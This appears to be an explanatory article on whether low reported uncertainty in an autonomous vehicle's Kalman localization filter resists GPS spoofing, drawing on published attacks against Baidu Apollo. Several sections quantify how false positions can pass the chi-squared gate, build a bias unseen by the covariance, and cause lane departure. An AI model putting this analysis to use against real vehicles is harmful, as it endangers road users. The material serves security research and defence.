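# Does low uncertainty in a localization filter protect autonomous vehicles against spoofing?

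## How a vehicle's filter estimates position and confidence

A localization filter is the algorithm in an autonomous vehicle that combines sensor readings into a running estimate of the vehicle's position, speed and orientation. With each position it also reports an uncertainty, which is how large the error is likely to be. For example, a driverless taxi on a two-lane city street might have a filter that reports a likely sideways error of a few centimetres. If someone nearby is broadcasting false satellite signals that make the taxi's GPS positions drift away from the true ones, does the low uncertainty mean the taxi will stay in its lane?

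If low uncertainty protected against spoofing, designers would gain some security with almost no extra work, because the vehicle already computes its uncertainty many times a second. Whether it does protect the vehicle depends on how that uncertainty is calculated, so this section begins with the sensors and the arithmetic.

### What each sensor supplies

GPS, the American satellite navigation system (the general term is GNSS), gives an absolute position wherever the receiver has a clear view of the sky. Without corrections, it is accurate to about 10 m, according to *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which describes the localization system of Apollo, the self-driving project of the Chinese company Baidu. Real-time kinematic positioning (RTK) reduces the error to centimetres by using corrections from a surveyed reference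 station. RTK works well in open country but poorly between tall buildings, which block the signals or reflect them so that they arrive by a longer path.

A LiDAR locator instead scans the vehicle's surroundings with lasers, and software shifts the scan across a stored map until the two agree best. Wan and colleagues match both the brightness of the reflections and the height of the surfaces, so that a newly paved road, which changes the brightness, does not disrupt the match. *Localization component design*, from the widely used open-source driving system Autoware, puts the error of LiDAR matching at about 10 cm in places rich in structure. It also lists conditions that make the match unstable: rural landscapes, tunnels, snow cover, buildings constructed or demolished since the area was mapped, and traffic that hides the surroundings.

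Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and software adds up these measurements to calculate the change in position. The sensors need no outside signal, so false satellite signals cannot affect their measurements. But small errors accumulate, and the estimated position drifts unless something corrects it. In Apollo's system, inertial sensors deliver data 200 times a second, compared with 10 times for LiDAR and 5 for GPS, and their data keeps the position estimate current between LiDAR and GPS readings.

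Many automated vehicles combine GPS, LiDAR and inertial sensors because these seldom fail at the same time. In one drive recorded by Wan and colleagues, an outdated map made the LiDAR position inaccurate, but RTK satellite positioning kept the combined estimate accurate. In another, blocked satellite signals disrupted RTK, and LiDAR kept the estimate accurate. On 48 km of regular roads, adding GPS to LiDAR and inertial sensors cut the root-mean-square horizontal error from 7.5 cm to 5.4 cm, but on roads with weak satellite reception it made no improvement, with an error of 7.0 cm before and 7.3 cm after.

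### The Kalman filter along one line

Localization systems usually combine sensor data with a Kalman filter. For *Drift with Devil*, a security analysis of Apollo's localization, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) surveyed the fusion papers at three leading robotics conferences in 2018 and 2019 and found that 14 of 18 used one. *An End-to-End Learning-Based Multi-Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Vehicle Localization* (2025) proposes a neural network as a replacement, but still describes Kalman filters, particle filters and graph optimization as the predominant methods.

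The filter can be explained with a single coordinate, the vehicle's sideways position $x$, measured in metres from the centre of its lane. The filter holds an estimate of $x$ and a variance $P$ for the error in that estimate. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so its unit is m². Corrected values are written with a hat and predicted values without one.

The cycle starts with a prediction. The inertial sensors indicate that the vehicle has moved sideways by $u$ since the last step, so the filter adds $u$ to its estimate. It also adds a variance $Q$ to allow for errors in the motion model:

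$$x = \hat{x}_{\text{old}} + u, \qquad P = \hat{P}_{\text{old}} + Q$$

Then a measurement $z$ arrives, with its own variance $R$. The gap between the measurement and the prediction is the innovation, $\nu = z - x$. The filter moves its estimate by a share of that gap, and the share is the Kalman gain $K$:

$$K = \frac{P}{P+R}, \qquad \hat{x} = x + K\nu, \qquad \hat{P} = (1-K)P$$

The gain lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the size of $P$ relative to $R$. The filter keeps most of its prediction when $P$ is much smaller than $R$, and moves most of the way to the measurement when $P$ is much larger.

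Suppose a filter's position estimate has a variance of 0.01 m² (a standard deviation of 10 cm), and it receives an unspoofed GPS reading with a variance of 0.04 m² (20 cm). The gain is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2, so if the reading falls 10 cm to the left of the prediction, the estimate moves 2 cm to the left. The variance falls to 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 m², a standard deviation of about 8.9 cm, regardless of how far the reading was from the prediction.

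Suppose also that $Q$ is 0.002 m² between one GPS reading and the next. The prediction step then raises the variance from 0.008 back to 0.01 m², so the gain at the next reading is again 0.2. A simple filter with constant $Q$ and $R$ settles into a cycle like this, and its reported uncertainty hardly varies from one cycle to the next.

### The same filter in matrix form

A real vehicle has more to estimate than one coordinate. Apollo's filter tracks 15 numbers: three each for position, velocity and orientation, and three each for the slowly changing offsets of the accelerometers and the gyroscopes. It is an error-state Kalman filter, which means that the inertial software computes the vehicle's motion and the filter estimates the errors in that computation and feeds corrections back. The general equations are those above with vectors and matrices in place of single numbers. The prediction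 is

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{F}\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{old}}, \qquad \mathbf{P} = \mathbf{F}\hat{\mathbf{P}}_{\text{old}}\mathbf{F}^{T} + \mathbf{Q}$$

and the update is

$$\boldsymbol{\nu} = \mathbf{z} - \mathbf{H}\mathbf{x}, \qquad \mathbf{S} = \mathbf{H}\mathbf{P}\mathbf{H}^{T} + \mathbf{R}, \qquad \mathbf{K} = \mathbf{P}\mathbf{H}^{T}\mathbf{S}^{-1}$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{x} + \mathbf{K}\boldsymbol{\nu}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{P}} = \mathbf{P} - \mathbf{K}\mathbf{H}\mathbf{P}$$

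The matrix $\mathbf{F}$ advances the state in time using the inertial data, and $\mathbf{H}$ selects the parts of the state that a given sensor measures. $\mathbf{S}$ is the expected variance of the innovation, the counterpart of $P + R$. The diagonal of $\mathbf{P}$ holds the variance of each quantity. Its other entries hold the covariances between errors, which allow a position reading to correct the velocity too. $\mathbf{Q}$ is typically a fixed matrix that engineers tune by hand. The filter applies the same update to GPS and LiDAR positions in turn, each with its own $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{R}$.

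### The gate against bad readings

Sensors occasionally produce wild values, and a filter that accepted every one would lurch about. Most designs therefore test a measurement before they use it. The common test is the chi-squared gate, which compares the square of the innovation with the variance that the filter expects it to have:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{\nu^2}{P+R}, \qquad \text{or in matrix form} \qquad \chi^2 = \boldsymbol{\nu}^{T}\mathbf{S}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\nu}$$

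If the result exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the measurement as an outlier. The usual threshold is 3.841 for one dimension and 5.991 for a two-dimensional position. When errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution and the variances are correct, a genuine reading exceeds the threshold one time in twenty.

In the example, the innovation was 0.1 m and the expected variance was 0.05 m², so $\chi^2$ is 0.01 / 0.05 = 0.2 and the reading passes easily. This filter would reject only readings more than about 44 cm from the prediction. Some filters discard a rejected reading, and others apply part of the correction. Autoware's filter skips the update, according to the *autoware_ekf_localizer* entry in ROS Index, a public catalogue of robot software.

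The gate compares each measurement with the filter's prediction because the vehicle's true position is unknown. The same test applies to every source, so a LiDAR position that disagrees too much with the prediction fails just as a GPS position would, even if the LiDAR position is correct.

### Three things called uncertainty

Engineers use "uncertainty" for both the filter's $P$ and a sensor reading's $R$, and readers easily mistake either one for the true error. Resolving much of the disagreement about spoofing requires distinguishing all three.

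The filter calculates $P$, whose diagonal gives the variance of the error "when the filter is properly modeled", according to *Impact Assessment of GNSS Spoofing Attacks on INS/GNSS Integrated Navigation System* (2018), a simulation study of satellite and inertial navigation. If the sensors don't behave as $Q$ and $R$ assume, the filter still calculates a small $P$, but that $P$ no longer describes how far off the estimate tends to be.

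Each $R$ applies to one reading from one sensor. Its quality depends on its source, which may be a calculation from current data or a constant set before the drive. Wan and colleagues calculate $R$ for each reading. For GPS, they use how much the individual satellite measurements disagree with the best-fitting position. For the LiDAR locator, they use how widely the good matches spread around the best match, but they set the variances for height and heading to constants. In Autoware, the GPS receiver supplies standard deviations, but the LiDAR matching uses preset values, and the developers write that they have no reliable way to determine better ones.

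The true error is the distance between the estimated position and the actual one, and nothing on board measures it. Wan and colleagues could measure it only afterwards, by reconstructing each route with slower offline methods. They had no such reference for tunnels and gave no error figures for them. On regular roads, with all three kinds of sensor working and no attacker, the typical horizontal error was 5.4 cm, but the largest was 55.1 cm.

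At least one public system raises alarms based on $P$ alone. Autoware's error monitor draws a confidence ellipse around the estimated position, by default at three standard deviations. It issues a warning when the ellipse reaches 0.25 m in the sideways direction and an error at 0.3 m. Three standard deviations for the example filter is about 0.27 m (3 × 8.9 cm), which would already trigger a warning, so production systems are expected to have somewhat lower uncertainty. Because the monitor checks only the computed uncertainty, it can't detect a wrong position estimate when $P$ is small.

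### GPS spoofing and the width of a lane

GPS spoofing means broadcasting false satellite signals so that a receiver computes a position the attacker chooses. Civilian GPS signals are weak by the time they reach the ground and, as Shen and colleagues note, the system does not authenticate them, so an attacker can imitate the satellites at higher power and the receiver locks on to the imitation. Jamming blocks the signals, and a driver or a computer notices that the position is missing, but a spoofed receiver continues to deliver positions that look normal.

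An attacker who knows only roughly where the receiver is will usually make its calculated position jump. One who can follow the target closely can make the false position match the true one at first and then move away gradually, which is harder to notice. Researchers have spoofed phones, drones, yachts and Tesla cars. Spoofing also happens outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite an investigation that identified 9,883 spoofing events in Russia from 2016 on, affecting the navigation systems of 1,311 civilian ships.

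In a vehicle with multi-sensor fusion, a spoofed position enters the filter as one more measurement $\mathbf{z}$ with a noise covariance $\mathbf{R}$. The filter still receives LiDAR and inertial data, so many researchers expected fusion to defeat spoofing.

For a car, sideways position errors are the dangerous ones. Control software steers toward the centre of the lane according to the estimated position. If the estimate is half a metre too far right, the software steers left, and the car ends up half a metre left of where it should be. In the systems that Shen and colleagues describe, the perception software detects obstacles but relies on localization to detect lane departure, so good obstacle detection does not prevent the error. They used standard American road dimensions and the width of Apollo's reference car to calculate how large a sideways deviation must be to be dangerous.

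| What happens | Local road | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| The car touches the lane line | 0.295 m | 0.745 m |
| The car goes off the road, past the shoulder | 0.895 m | 1.945 m |
| The whole car is in the neighbouring lane | 2.405 m | 2.855 m |

The local figures assume a car 2.11 m wide, including mirrors, in a 2.7 m lane with a 0.6 m shoulder. On a two-way street, a shift of 2.405 m to the left puts the car in the opposite lane. These are geometric limits for one car on standard roads. With a wider vehicle or a narrower shoulder, a smaller shift would take the vehicle off the road.

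For the example filter, an error of 0.895 m is ten standard deviations. If the filter's errors were Gaussian noise of the size it reports, no fleet would ever see one that large, which is why low reported uncertainty seems so reassuring. That calculation does not account for bias, a systematic error that averaging does not remove. A false GPS position that pulls steadily to one side produces this kind of error.

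### What is public about current systems

How far all this applies to the vehicles now on the road is difficult to say, because most companies do not publish their filters.

Apollo is the best documented of the commercial systems, but its documentation is still partial. Wan and colleagues published the design, but Baidu released the working filter only as a compiled program, without source code. *The Ghost Navigator*, a later security study by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, reports that Apollo used this fusion software from version 2.0 through version 10.0 and calls it a black box with proprietary strategies. The software's settings matter for spoofing because Apollo uses satellite positions all the time in one mode and only to initialize the system in another.

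Autoware is open source, and its default is closer to Apollo's second mode. LiDAR matching supplies the position, and GPS only helps find the starting point. Operators can instead choose a GPS-based source, or add a package that accepts GPS positions based on their reported standard deviation. A spoofing result for a filter that continuously uses GPS does not apply to an Autoware vehicle with default settings.

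Companies describe their own localization systems in general terms. Waymo matches live sensor data to its own detailed maps so that it doesn't rely on GPS alone, and fits two inertial systems that check each other. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi subsidiary, compares sensor data with a map, uses GPS, accelerometers, gyroscopes and wheel speeds, and locates its vehicles to within a few centimetres, according to Amazon Science's *How Zoox vehicles find themselves in an ever changing world*. NVIDIA's system matches landmarks to a high-definition map and outputs a position, an orientation and the uncertainty of both. Tesla's driver-assistance system relies mainly on cameras and uses map data for greater accuracy, according to the company's guidance for owners, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*.

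None of these descriptions gives the gain, the gate or the source of $R$, so an outsider cannot work out what a false GPS position would do. Security researchers have therefore studied filters they could obtain or build. Shen and colleagues ran their attacks on Apollo's compiled program. Zhang and colleagues used that program, an open-source filter called Shenlan, and a third filter they wrote to imitate the kind of fusion they could not inspect.

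## The case that a confident filter resists spoofing

Shen and colleagues cite several works as sources for the expectation that multi-sensor fusion would defeat GPS spoofing, including a 2012 review of antispoofing techniques by Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, a 2017 study of ships under false GPS signals by Bhatti and Humphreys, and a 2017 fusion algorithm for autonomous vehicles by Lee, Cho and Min. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim (2026) hijack drones through a different weakness but still regard ordinary GPS spoofing as trivial for a modern fusion system to detect.

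Those works are about fusion in general. The stronger view, that low uncertainty itself protects a vehicle, rests on three properties of the filter. When the uncertainty $P$ is small, the Kalman gain is small, so the filter gives each GPS reading little weight. A small $P$ also narrows the chi-squared gate, so the filter rejects false positions that a wider gate would accept. Between GPS readings, unspoofed LiDAR positions pull the estimate back. If all this holds, a designer could use $P$ as a rough measure of how hard the vehicle is to spoof.

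### How far one false reading can move the estimate

The effect of the gain and the gate can be worked out exactly in one dimension. A GPS reading moves the estimate by $K\nu$, and the gate accepts the reading only if $\nu^2/(P+R)$ is at most 3.841, which is 1.96 squared. The largest innovation that passes is therefore $1.96\sqrt{P+R}$, and the largest shift that one accepted reading can cause is

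$$|K\nu|_{\max} = \frac{P}{P+R}\times 1.96\sqrt{P+R} = \frac{1.96\,P}{\sqrt{P+R}}$$

The table gives the result for a GPS variance of 0.04 m², as in the earlier example, and four levels of filter uncertainty.

| Filter's standard deviation | $P$ | Gain | Largest accepted innovation | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 0.0025 m² | 0.06 | 0.40 m | 0.02 m |
| 10 cm | 0.01 m² | 0.20 | 0.44 m | 0.09 m |
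| 30 cm | 0.09 m² | 0.69 | 0.71 m | 0.49 m |
| 60 cm | 0.36 m² | 0.90 | 1.24 m | 1.12 m |

When the filter's position estimate has a standard deviation of 60 cm, a single false reading can move the estimate by more than 0.895 m, the error that takes Apollo's reference car off a local road. When the standard deviation is 10 cm, the same reading can move the estimate only about a thirteenth as far.

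Most of the protection comes from the lower gain. Between the 60 cm and 10 cm rows, the gain falls by a factor of 4.5 and the gate narrows by a factor of 2.8. Below 10 cm, the gate barely narrows because the variance of the GPS reading keeps it open to about 0.39 m, however small $P$ becomes.

The bound doesn't depend on how the attacker chooses the false position. A weaker bound holds for any variance $R$ that the GPS receiver assigns to the reading. A smaller $R$ raises the gain and lets each reading move the estimate farther, but never by more than $1.96\sqrt{P}$, or about 20 cm for the filter with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Both bounds require the filter to discard rejected readings entirely, since otherwise the attacker can move the estimate with those as well.

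Control engineers have made the same argument for systems very different from cars. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, Murguia and Ruths (2017) consider any linear system with Gaussian noise, tracked by a Kalman filter and monitored by a chi-squared test, and use a chemical reactor as their example. They derive an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do by altering sensor readings without raising an alarm. But they also point out that the chi-squared test is limited because it uses only one measurement at a time. They compare it with a cumulative test, which adds up evidence from successive measurements and so responds better to small, persistent errors.

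Small shifts can add up in a vehicle too. After the filter accepts a false reading, it measures the next innovation from the shifted estimate, so another false reading can pass the gate and move the estimate again. If GPS were the only source of position and $P$ returned to 0.01 m² before every reading, eleven false readings at the gate's limit would move the estimate more than 0.895 m. Low uncertainty therefore slows an attack on a filter with one position source but doesn't stop it, so the case for resistance depends heavily on LiDAR.

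### How LiDAR corrections limit the error

Suppose that five honest LiDAR positions arrive after each GPS reading, each with a standard deviation of 10 cm (a variance $R_L$ of 0.01 m²). The filter with $P$ at 0.01 m² has a variance of 0.008 m² once it has processed the GPS reading. Each LiDAR position then removes part of the false shift. Leaving aside the variance that the prediction steps add, which would strengthen the corrections slightly, the fraction of the shift that survives $n$ LiDAR positions is

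$$\frac{1}{1 + n\hat{P}/R_L} = \frac{1}{1 + 5 \times 0.008/0.01} = 0.2$$

LiDAR shrinks a shift of 8.8 cm to less than 2 cm before the next false reading arrives. If the attacker repeats the largest acceptable shift every time, the error levels off at about 11 cm instead of climbing steadily. At that point, each new shift only replaces the error that LiDAR has just removed. If the LiDAR positions were less accurate, with a standard deviation of 30 cm, the error would level off at about 28 cm even if $P$ before each GPS reading stayed the same.

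The filter receives these corrections only while the LiDAR positions pass the gate, and a low $P$ helps here too. After the 8.8 cm shift, a correct LiDAR position differs from the estimate by 8.8 cm, and the gate accepts anything within 26 cm. If the filter's standard deviation is 60 cm, one false reading moves the estimate by 1.12 m and cuts the variance to 0.036 m², which leaves a LiDAR gate of 42 cm. The filter then rejects the correct position as an outlier, which begins what Shen and colleagues call the take-over effect. With these sensor variances, the filter still accepts LiDAR after one worst-case false reading if its standard deviation before the reading was below about 24 cm.

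### Shen and colleagues' derivation

Shen and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. They follow an error through the shortest sequence that contains every kind of input: a false GPS reading, an inertial prediction, a LiDAR correction and a second false GPS reading. Here $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the distances between the false positions and the vehicle's true ones, and $d$ is the resulting error in the estimate at each stage:

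$$d_1 = K_1\delta_1$$

$$d_{\text{imu}} = F\,d_1$$

$$d_{\text{lidar}} = d_{\text{imu}} - K_L(\Delta + d_{\text{imu}})$$

$$d_2 = d_{\text{lidar}} + K_2(\delta_2 - d_{\text{lidar}})$$

The first line repeats the gain argument. In the second line, $F$ carries the error forward in time. Because a position reading also corrects the velocity, a false one can leave the filter with a wrong sideways speed, which the inertial prediction turns into more position error. In the third line, LiDAR removes a share $K_L$ of the error. The last line adds a share of the remaining distance between the second false position and the estimate.

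The term $\Delta$ is the gap between the LiDAR position and the estimate the filter would have had without an attack. It belongs in the third line only if one measures the error from the estimate before the LiDAR correction. An unattacked filter would have received the same pull toward the LiDAR position, so $\Delta$ cancels when one compares the attacked and unattacked filters after the correction, and the error is $(1-K_L)\,d_{\text{imu}}$. The gap can still affect whether the LiDAR position passes the gate, because a position already some way from the estimate is easier to push out of bounds.

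Shen and colleagues concluded from the equations that, apart from the false positions, four factors influence the final error: the filter's uncertainty at the start, the LiDAR locator's reported uncertainty, the gap $\Delta$ and the inertial data. They then varied each factor in turn on Apollo's compiled filter, using synthetic data and the most damaging pair of false readings they could find.

A larger initial $P$ produced a larger error, as the theory predicts. A larger LiDAR variance also increased the error, up to a plateau. As the gap grew, the error first shrank, then the estimate moved to the opposite side, and finally the error increased once the filter began rejecting LiDAR. Stronger acceleration in the inertial data generally increased the error.

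The test of the initial $P$ is the most direct evidence for the view that confidence protects against spoofing. Shen and colleagues could not set $P$ by hand, so they changed the variance attached to the LiDAR positions before the attack while keeping the positions themselves exactly right. Only this variance differed between runs, so the vehicle was located equally well in each, yet the same kind of attack did more damage when $P$ was high.

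### The worst-case search on Apollo's filter

To find out how much damage a longer attack could do, Shen and colleagues searched for the most harmful false positions in ten-second windows. In the Apollo configuration they tested, GPS positions arrive once a second and LiDAR positions five times a second, both slower than the rates in Wan and colleagues' description of the system. Each window therefore contained ten false GPS readings. Shen and colleagues gave each one the median GPS variance from real data, so that it looked as reliable as an ordinary reading. At each step, the search used the filter's own output to pick the false position that moved the estimate farthest, so it relied on information that an attacker on the road would not have. They call the result an "upper bound", which is a little too strong because picking the most harmful position one step at a time does not guarantee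 the most harmful sequence of ten.

They ran the search on two sets of data. One was synthetic, with a car driving at a constant 45 miles per hour on a straight road and no error in the unspoofed positions. The other was recorded on a real 257-second drive in Sunnyvale, California, and Apollo had released it for testing localization.

| Largest sideways error within ten seconds | Synthetic data | Real drive |
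|---|---|---|
| At most 0.076 m | All windows | 9.7% of windows |
| Below 0.895 m, the off-road threshold on a local road | All windows | 76% of windows |
| Above 2 m | None | 14% of windows |

The synthetic result fits the three-part argument well. According to Shen and colleagues, the gate limited the shift from the first false reading to at most about 0.06 m, and five LiDAR corrections then removed most of that shift before the next false reading. Nine more false readings added almost nothing. They conclude that this kind of fusion generally improves security against GPS spoofing.

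In the real drive, the protection usually held but sometimes failed badly. In every window with an error above 2 m, the error grew exponentially, and the logs show that the filter was rejecting LiDAR positions by the later part of these windows. When Shen and colleagues removed LiDAR from the synthetic data, the error grew in much the same way. The attacks were also short, at ten seconds each. An error that stays below 0.895 m shows that the vehicle was hard to mislead during those ten seconds, but it is little evidence of how the vehicle would fare against an attacker who can wait for a better moment.

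The same group had earlier reported a much larger error on synthetic data. In a preliminary poster, *Security Analysis of Multi-Sensor Fusion based Localization in Autonomous Vehicles*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2019) also attacked Apollo's filter in noise-free data on a straight road at constant speed, with exact positions in place of LiDAR. They reported that their best attack caused an error of nearly 2 m after ten false readings, about 26 times the later maximum. The filter did resist two simple patterns of false positions, which barely moved its estimate.

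Neither publication explains the difference. One possible cause is the variance assigned to the LiDAR positions, which the 2020 study set to the median from real data and the poster does not report. If that variance was much larger in 2019, the corrections would have been much weaker. The 2020 result deserves more weight because the study is fuller and its settings are better documented. But the 0.076 m error comes from one filter with one set of variances, and noise-free data alone may not guarantee an error that small.

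### Which conditions accompanied the large errors

Shen and colleagues next asked why some windows of the real drive were so much worse than others. They fitted an exponential curve to the error in each window and counted the window as a take-over if the error clearly grew exponentially. They then used Pearson's correlation and the odds ratio to test how closely each of the four influences was associated with a take-over. Pearson's correlation $r$ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The odds ratio, which accompanies Fisher's exact test, compares the odds of a take-over when an influence is high with the odds when it is low, so 1 means no difference.

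| Factor | Correlation $r$ | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's initial uncertainty | 0.42 | 21.09 |
| LiDAR locator's reported uncertainty | 0.44 | 11.78 |
| Gap between LiDAR and the unattacked estimate | 0.12 | 5.91 |
| Inertial data | 0.01 | 1.95 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that take-overs happen when the filter is relatively unconfident. They had set thresholds for a strong association at 0.5 for the correlation and 9 for the odds ratio. Both kinds of uncertainty pass the odds ratio threshold but miss the correlation threshold, although Shen and colleagues describe them as very close. A correlation of 0.42 means that initial uncertainty accounts for about 18% of the variation, so much of the rest could have other causes.

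The gate could explain the weak result for the LiDAR gap. If the gap matters mainly through the gate, it has little effect until it is large enough for the filter to reject LiDAR, and a linear correlation captures such a threshold poorly. The inertial result is weaker still, but a single drive on local roads may not include much variety of motion, and later researchers dispute whether motion matters so little.

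The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. For both kinds of uncertainty, the reported probability of correlations this large arising by chance is below one in a billion. That calculation treats every window as an independent observation, but ten-second windows that start one second apart share nine seconds of data. A 257-second drive contains only about 25 non-overlapping windows. With 25 independent observations, a correlation as large as 0.42 would arise by chance about 4% of the time, just under the usual 5% threshold for significance.

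The factors are also hard to separate because a high LiDAR variance raises the filter's own $P$ over the following seconds, so the two tend to rise together. Both may also rise where the LiDAR match really is poor, so the correlation does not establish whether the reported uncertainty or the underlying inaccuracy enabled the attack. Shen and colleagues also read the initial $P$ at the point where exponential growth began, a moment they could identify only from the outcome.

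The correlations are therefore most useful as a check on the mechanism. The equations predict that high uncertainty should make a take-over easier. In the synthetic tests, raising uncertainty alone increased the error, and the real drive shows the same pattern with ordinary sensor noise. The correlations do not establish a level of $P$ below which a vehicle is safe, or show that the pattern would be equally strong in another city or with another filter.

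Shen and colleagues call improving the confidence of both the filter and the LiDAR locator a fundamental direction for defence. This would take better sensors and better matching, since they attribute the periods of low confidence to sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms. They doubt that this will come soon, because even the expensive sensors on autonomous vehicles left enough noise for the attack to exploit.

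### GPS uncertainty and update rates

The four factors leave out the variance of the GPS readings and the sensors' update rates, though the arithmetic suggests both should matter. Shen and colleagues held the variance at its median and the update rates fixed throughout the search. Chang and colleagues (2022) included both GNSS uncertainty and update frequency among the influences on a spoofed estimate in their analytic model of a filter that combines GNSS, inertial and LiDAR data.

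The one-dimensional filter shows why both the GPS variance and the update rates belong there. A higher GPS variance lowers the gain, so a false reading at the limit of the gate moves the estimate less. The update rates determine how many genuine corrections arrive between false readings. In the earlier example, with $P$ at 0.01 m² before each GPS reading and five LiDAR positions after it, the error levelled off at about 11 cm. It would level off at about 20 cm with one LiDAR position per GPS reading, and at about 10 cm with ten. Two vehicles can therefore report the same $P$ just before a GPS reading, yet a persistent attacker can push one twice as far as the other.

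In a later thesis, Chang still writes that multi-sensor fusion systems can suppress spoofing signals. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) cites both the 2022 model and Shen and colleagues' study in its review of earlier work, and says that methods in this area often depend on fusion settings and other factors. The same caution applies to the numbers here, which all change with $Q$, $R$ and the order in which readings arrive.

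### From a small error to a safe vehicle

Limiting the error in the estimate also does not guarantee the vehicle's safety. Panda (2026), in *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery*, simulated a drone that steers among moving obstacles with a learned navigation policy. Innovation tests restricted the false GNSS positions that its Kalman filter would accept. Attacks found by a search within those restrictions still cut the mission success rate from about 98% to 28–29% and raised the median collision rate from 2% to 70–72%. The drone's filter had no LiDAR positions to correct it, so it lacked the strongest part of the protection in Apollo's design. But the result shows that errors small enough to pass the innovation tests can still cause a crash when the margins are tight.

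The case establishes only that, for a given false GPS input, a lower $P$ means a smaller error in the estimate, provided that the LiDAR and inertial inputs are genuine and the filter's model of its sensors is right. The second condition matters because a designer can lower $P$ by choosing a smaller $Q$, without making the vehicle any better at finding its position. The smaller gain then applies to genuine readings as well. In the example, five LiDAR positions leave 20% of an error when the filter's standard deviation before the GPS reading is 10 cm, but 46% when it is 5 cm. If the lower figure is unjustified, the filter will be slower to correct every error it already has, including one that an attacker introduced.

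## The case that reported uncertainty cannot register an attack

Critics of the confidence argument point out that low uncertainty can limit how far a false reading moves the estimate without showing that the reading is false. A standard Kalman filter computes its uncertainty, $P$, without using the measured values, so $P$ is the same whether the GPS positions are genuine or spoofed.

### Why $P$ does not depend on the readings

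In the one-dimensional filter, the formulas for $P$ contain only the previous variance, $Q$ and the gain $K$, which comes from $P$ and $R$. The measurement $z$ affects only the estimate, through the innovation. An engineer who knew the starting variance, $Q$, $R$ and when readings would arrive could therefore compute every value of $P$ before the drive began. The matrix version adds $\mathbf{F}$ and $\mathbf{H}$, and the same holds as long as neither depends on the readings.

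The textbook *Optimal Filtering* (Anderson and Moore, 1979) notes that engineers can compute the filter's gain and error covariance before it runs, and that no set of measurements removes more uncertainty than any other. Lall's Stanford lecture slides, *The Kalman filter*, make the same point for linear models with Gaussian noise.

*Strategies to Design Signals to Spoof Kalman Filter* (Zhang, Zhou and Tokekar, 2017) compares two copies of a filter that start with the same estimate and covariance. One copy receives true measurements and the other receives the same measurements with false signals added. The two covariances are identical at every step. The gap between the two estimates depends only on the false signals and the filter's settings, so an attacker who knew those settings could predict the effect.

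The chi-squared gate creates an exception, because a filter that rejects a reading and skips the update does not reduce its variance. After a rejected reading, the example filter would report a standard deviation of 10 cm instead of 8.9 cm. The two copies therefore report the same $P$ only if they accept and reject the same readings. But a missing reading, for instance when a bridge blocks the satellites, would cause the same increase, so the increase is weak evidence of an attack. A false position that passes the gate causes no increase.

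### How a constant offset becomes a bias

Suppose an attacker shifts every GPS position sideways by a distance $o$, and the usual random noise $v$ remains. If the filter's prediction has an error $e$, the innovation is $o + v - e$. The filter adds a share $K$ of that to its estimate, so the new error is

$$e_{\text{next}} = (1-K)\,e + K v + K o$$

The noise averages to zero over many runs, which leaves the bias $b$:

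$$b_{\text{next}} = (1-K)\,b + K o$$

The prediction step does not change $b$, because the inertial data are genuine and their errors also average to zero. A constant offset adds nothing to the spread of the errors around their average, so that spread is still $P$. The true mean squared error is therefore

$$E[e^2] = P + b^2$$

and the filter reports only the first term.

The example filter has $Q$ = 0.002 m², a GPS variance of 0.04 m² and a gain of 0.2. The table shows what happens when GPS is its only source of position and every GPS reading is 0.4 m off to the same side. The table leaves out random noise.

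| GPS reading | Innovation | $\chi^2$ (limit 3.841) | Bias afterwards | Reported standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.40 m | 3.20 | 0.08 m | 0.09 m |
| 2nd | 0.32 m | 2.05 | 0.14 m | 0.09 m |
| 5th | 0.16 m | 0.54 | 0.27 m | 0.09 m |
| 10th | 0.05 m | 0.06 | 0.36 m | 0.09 m |

After ten readings, the bias is four times the reported standard deviation and exceeds 0.295 m, the deviation at which Apollo's reference car touches the lane line on a local road. The true mean squared error is about 17 times the variance the filter reports. Autoware's error monitor would give the same output in every row.

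Every reading passed the gate, each more easily than the one before. With random noise, the first reading would fail about 43% of the time, but the chance of failure would fall toward the usual 5% as the bias grows. Rejecting a reading would delay the bias but not reduce it.

A filter with lower uncertainty would also delay the attack's effect. With a smaller $Q$ that keeps the standard deviation at 5 cm before each reading, the gain is 0.06 and the bias is 0.18 m after ten readings. After forty, it is 0.36 m, more than seven times the reported standard deviation. Any gain above zero eventually brings the estimate to the false position, where a lower reported uncertainty understates the error more.

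With five unspoofed LiDAR positions after each GPS reading, as in the earlier example, the bias would peak at just under 10 cm, but the attack would still not change $P$.

### Liu and colleagues' test on an aircraft filter

Real navigation filters are not quite linear, so false readings could affect the covariance $P$. *Impact Assessment of GNSS Spoofing Attacks on INS/GNSS Integrated Navigation System*, by Yang Liu and colleagues, examines this possibility. It describes the filter as two loops, one that calculates the gain and the covariance and another that updates the estimate. The first loop affects the second only through the gain, and the second does not affect the first.

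The exception arises because the matrix $\mathbf{F}$, which advances the state in time, depends on the vehicle's position and motion. Some systems calculate $\mathbf{F}$ along a route fixed in advance. Others calculate it from the raw inertial solution and correct only the final output. False GPS positions cannot affect $\mathbf{F}$ in either design, so they cannot change $\mathbf{P}$ through it. But many systems, including Apollo's, feed the filter's corrections back into the inertial solution, so a false position changes $\mathbf{F}$, which in turn changes $\mathbf{P}$.

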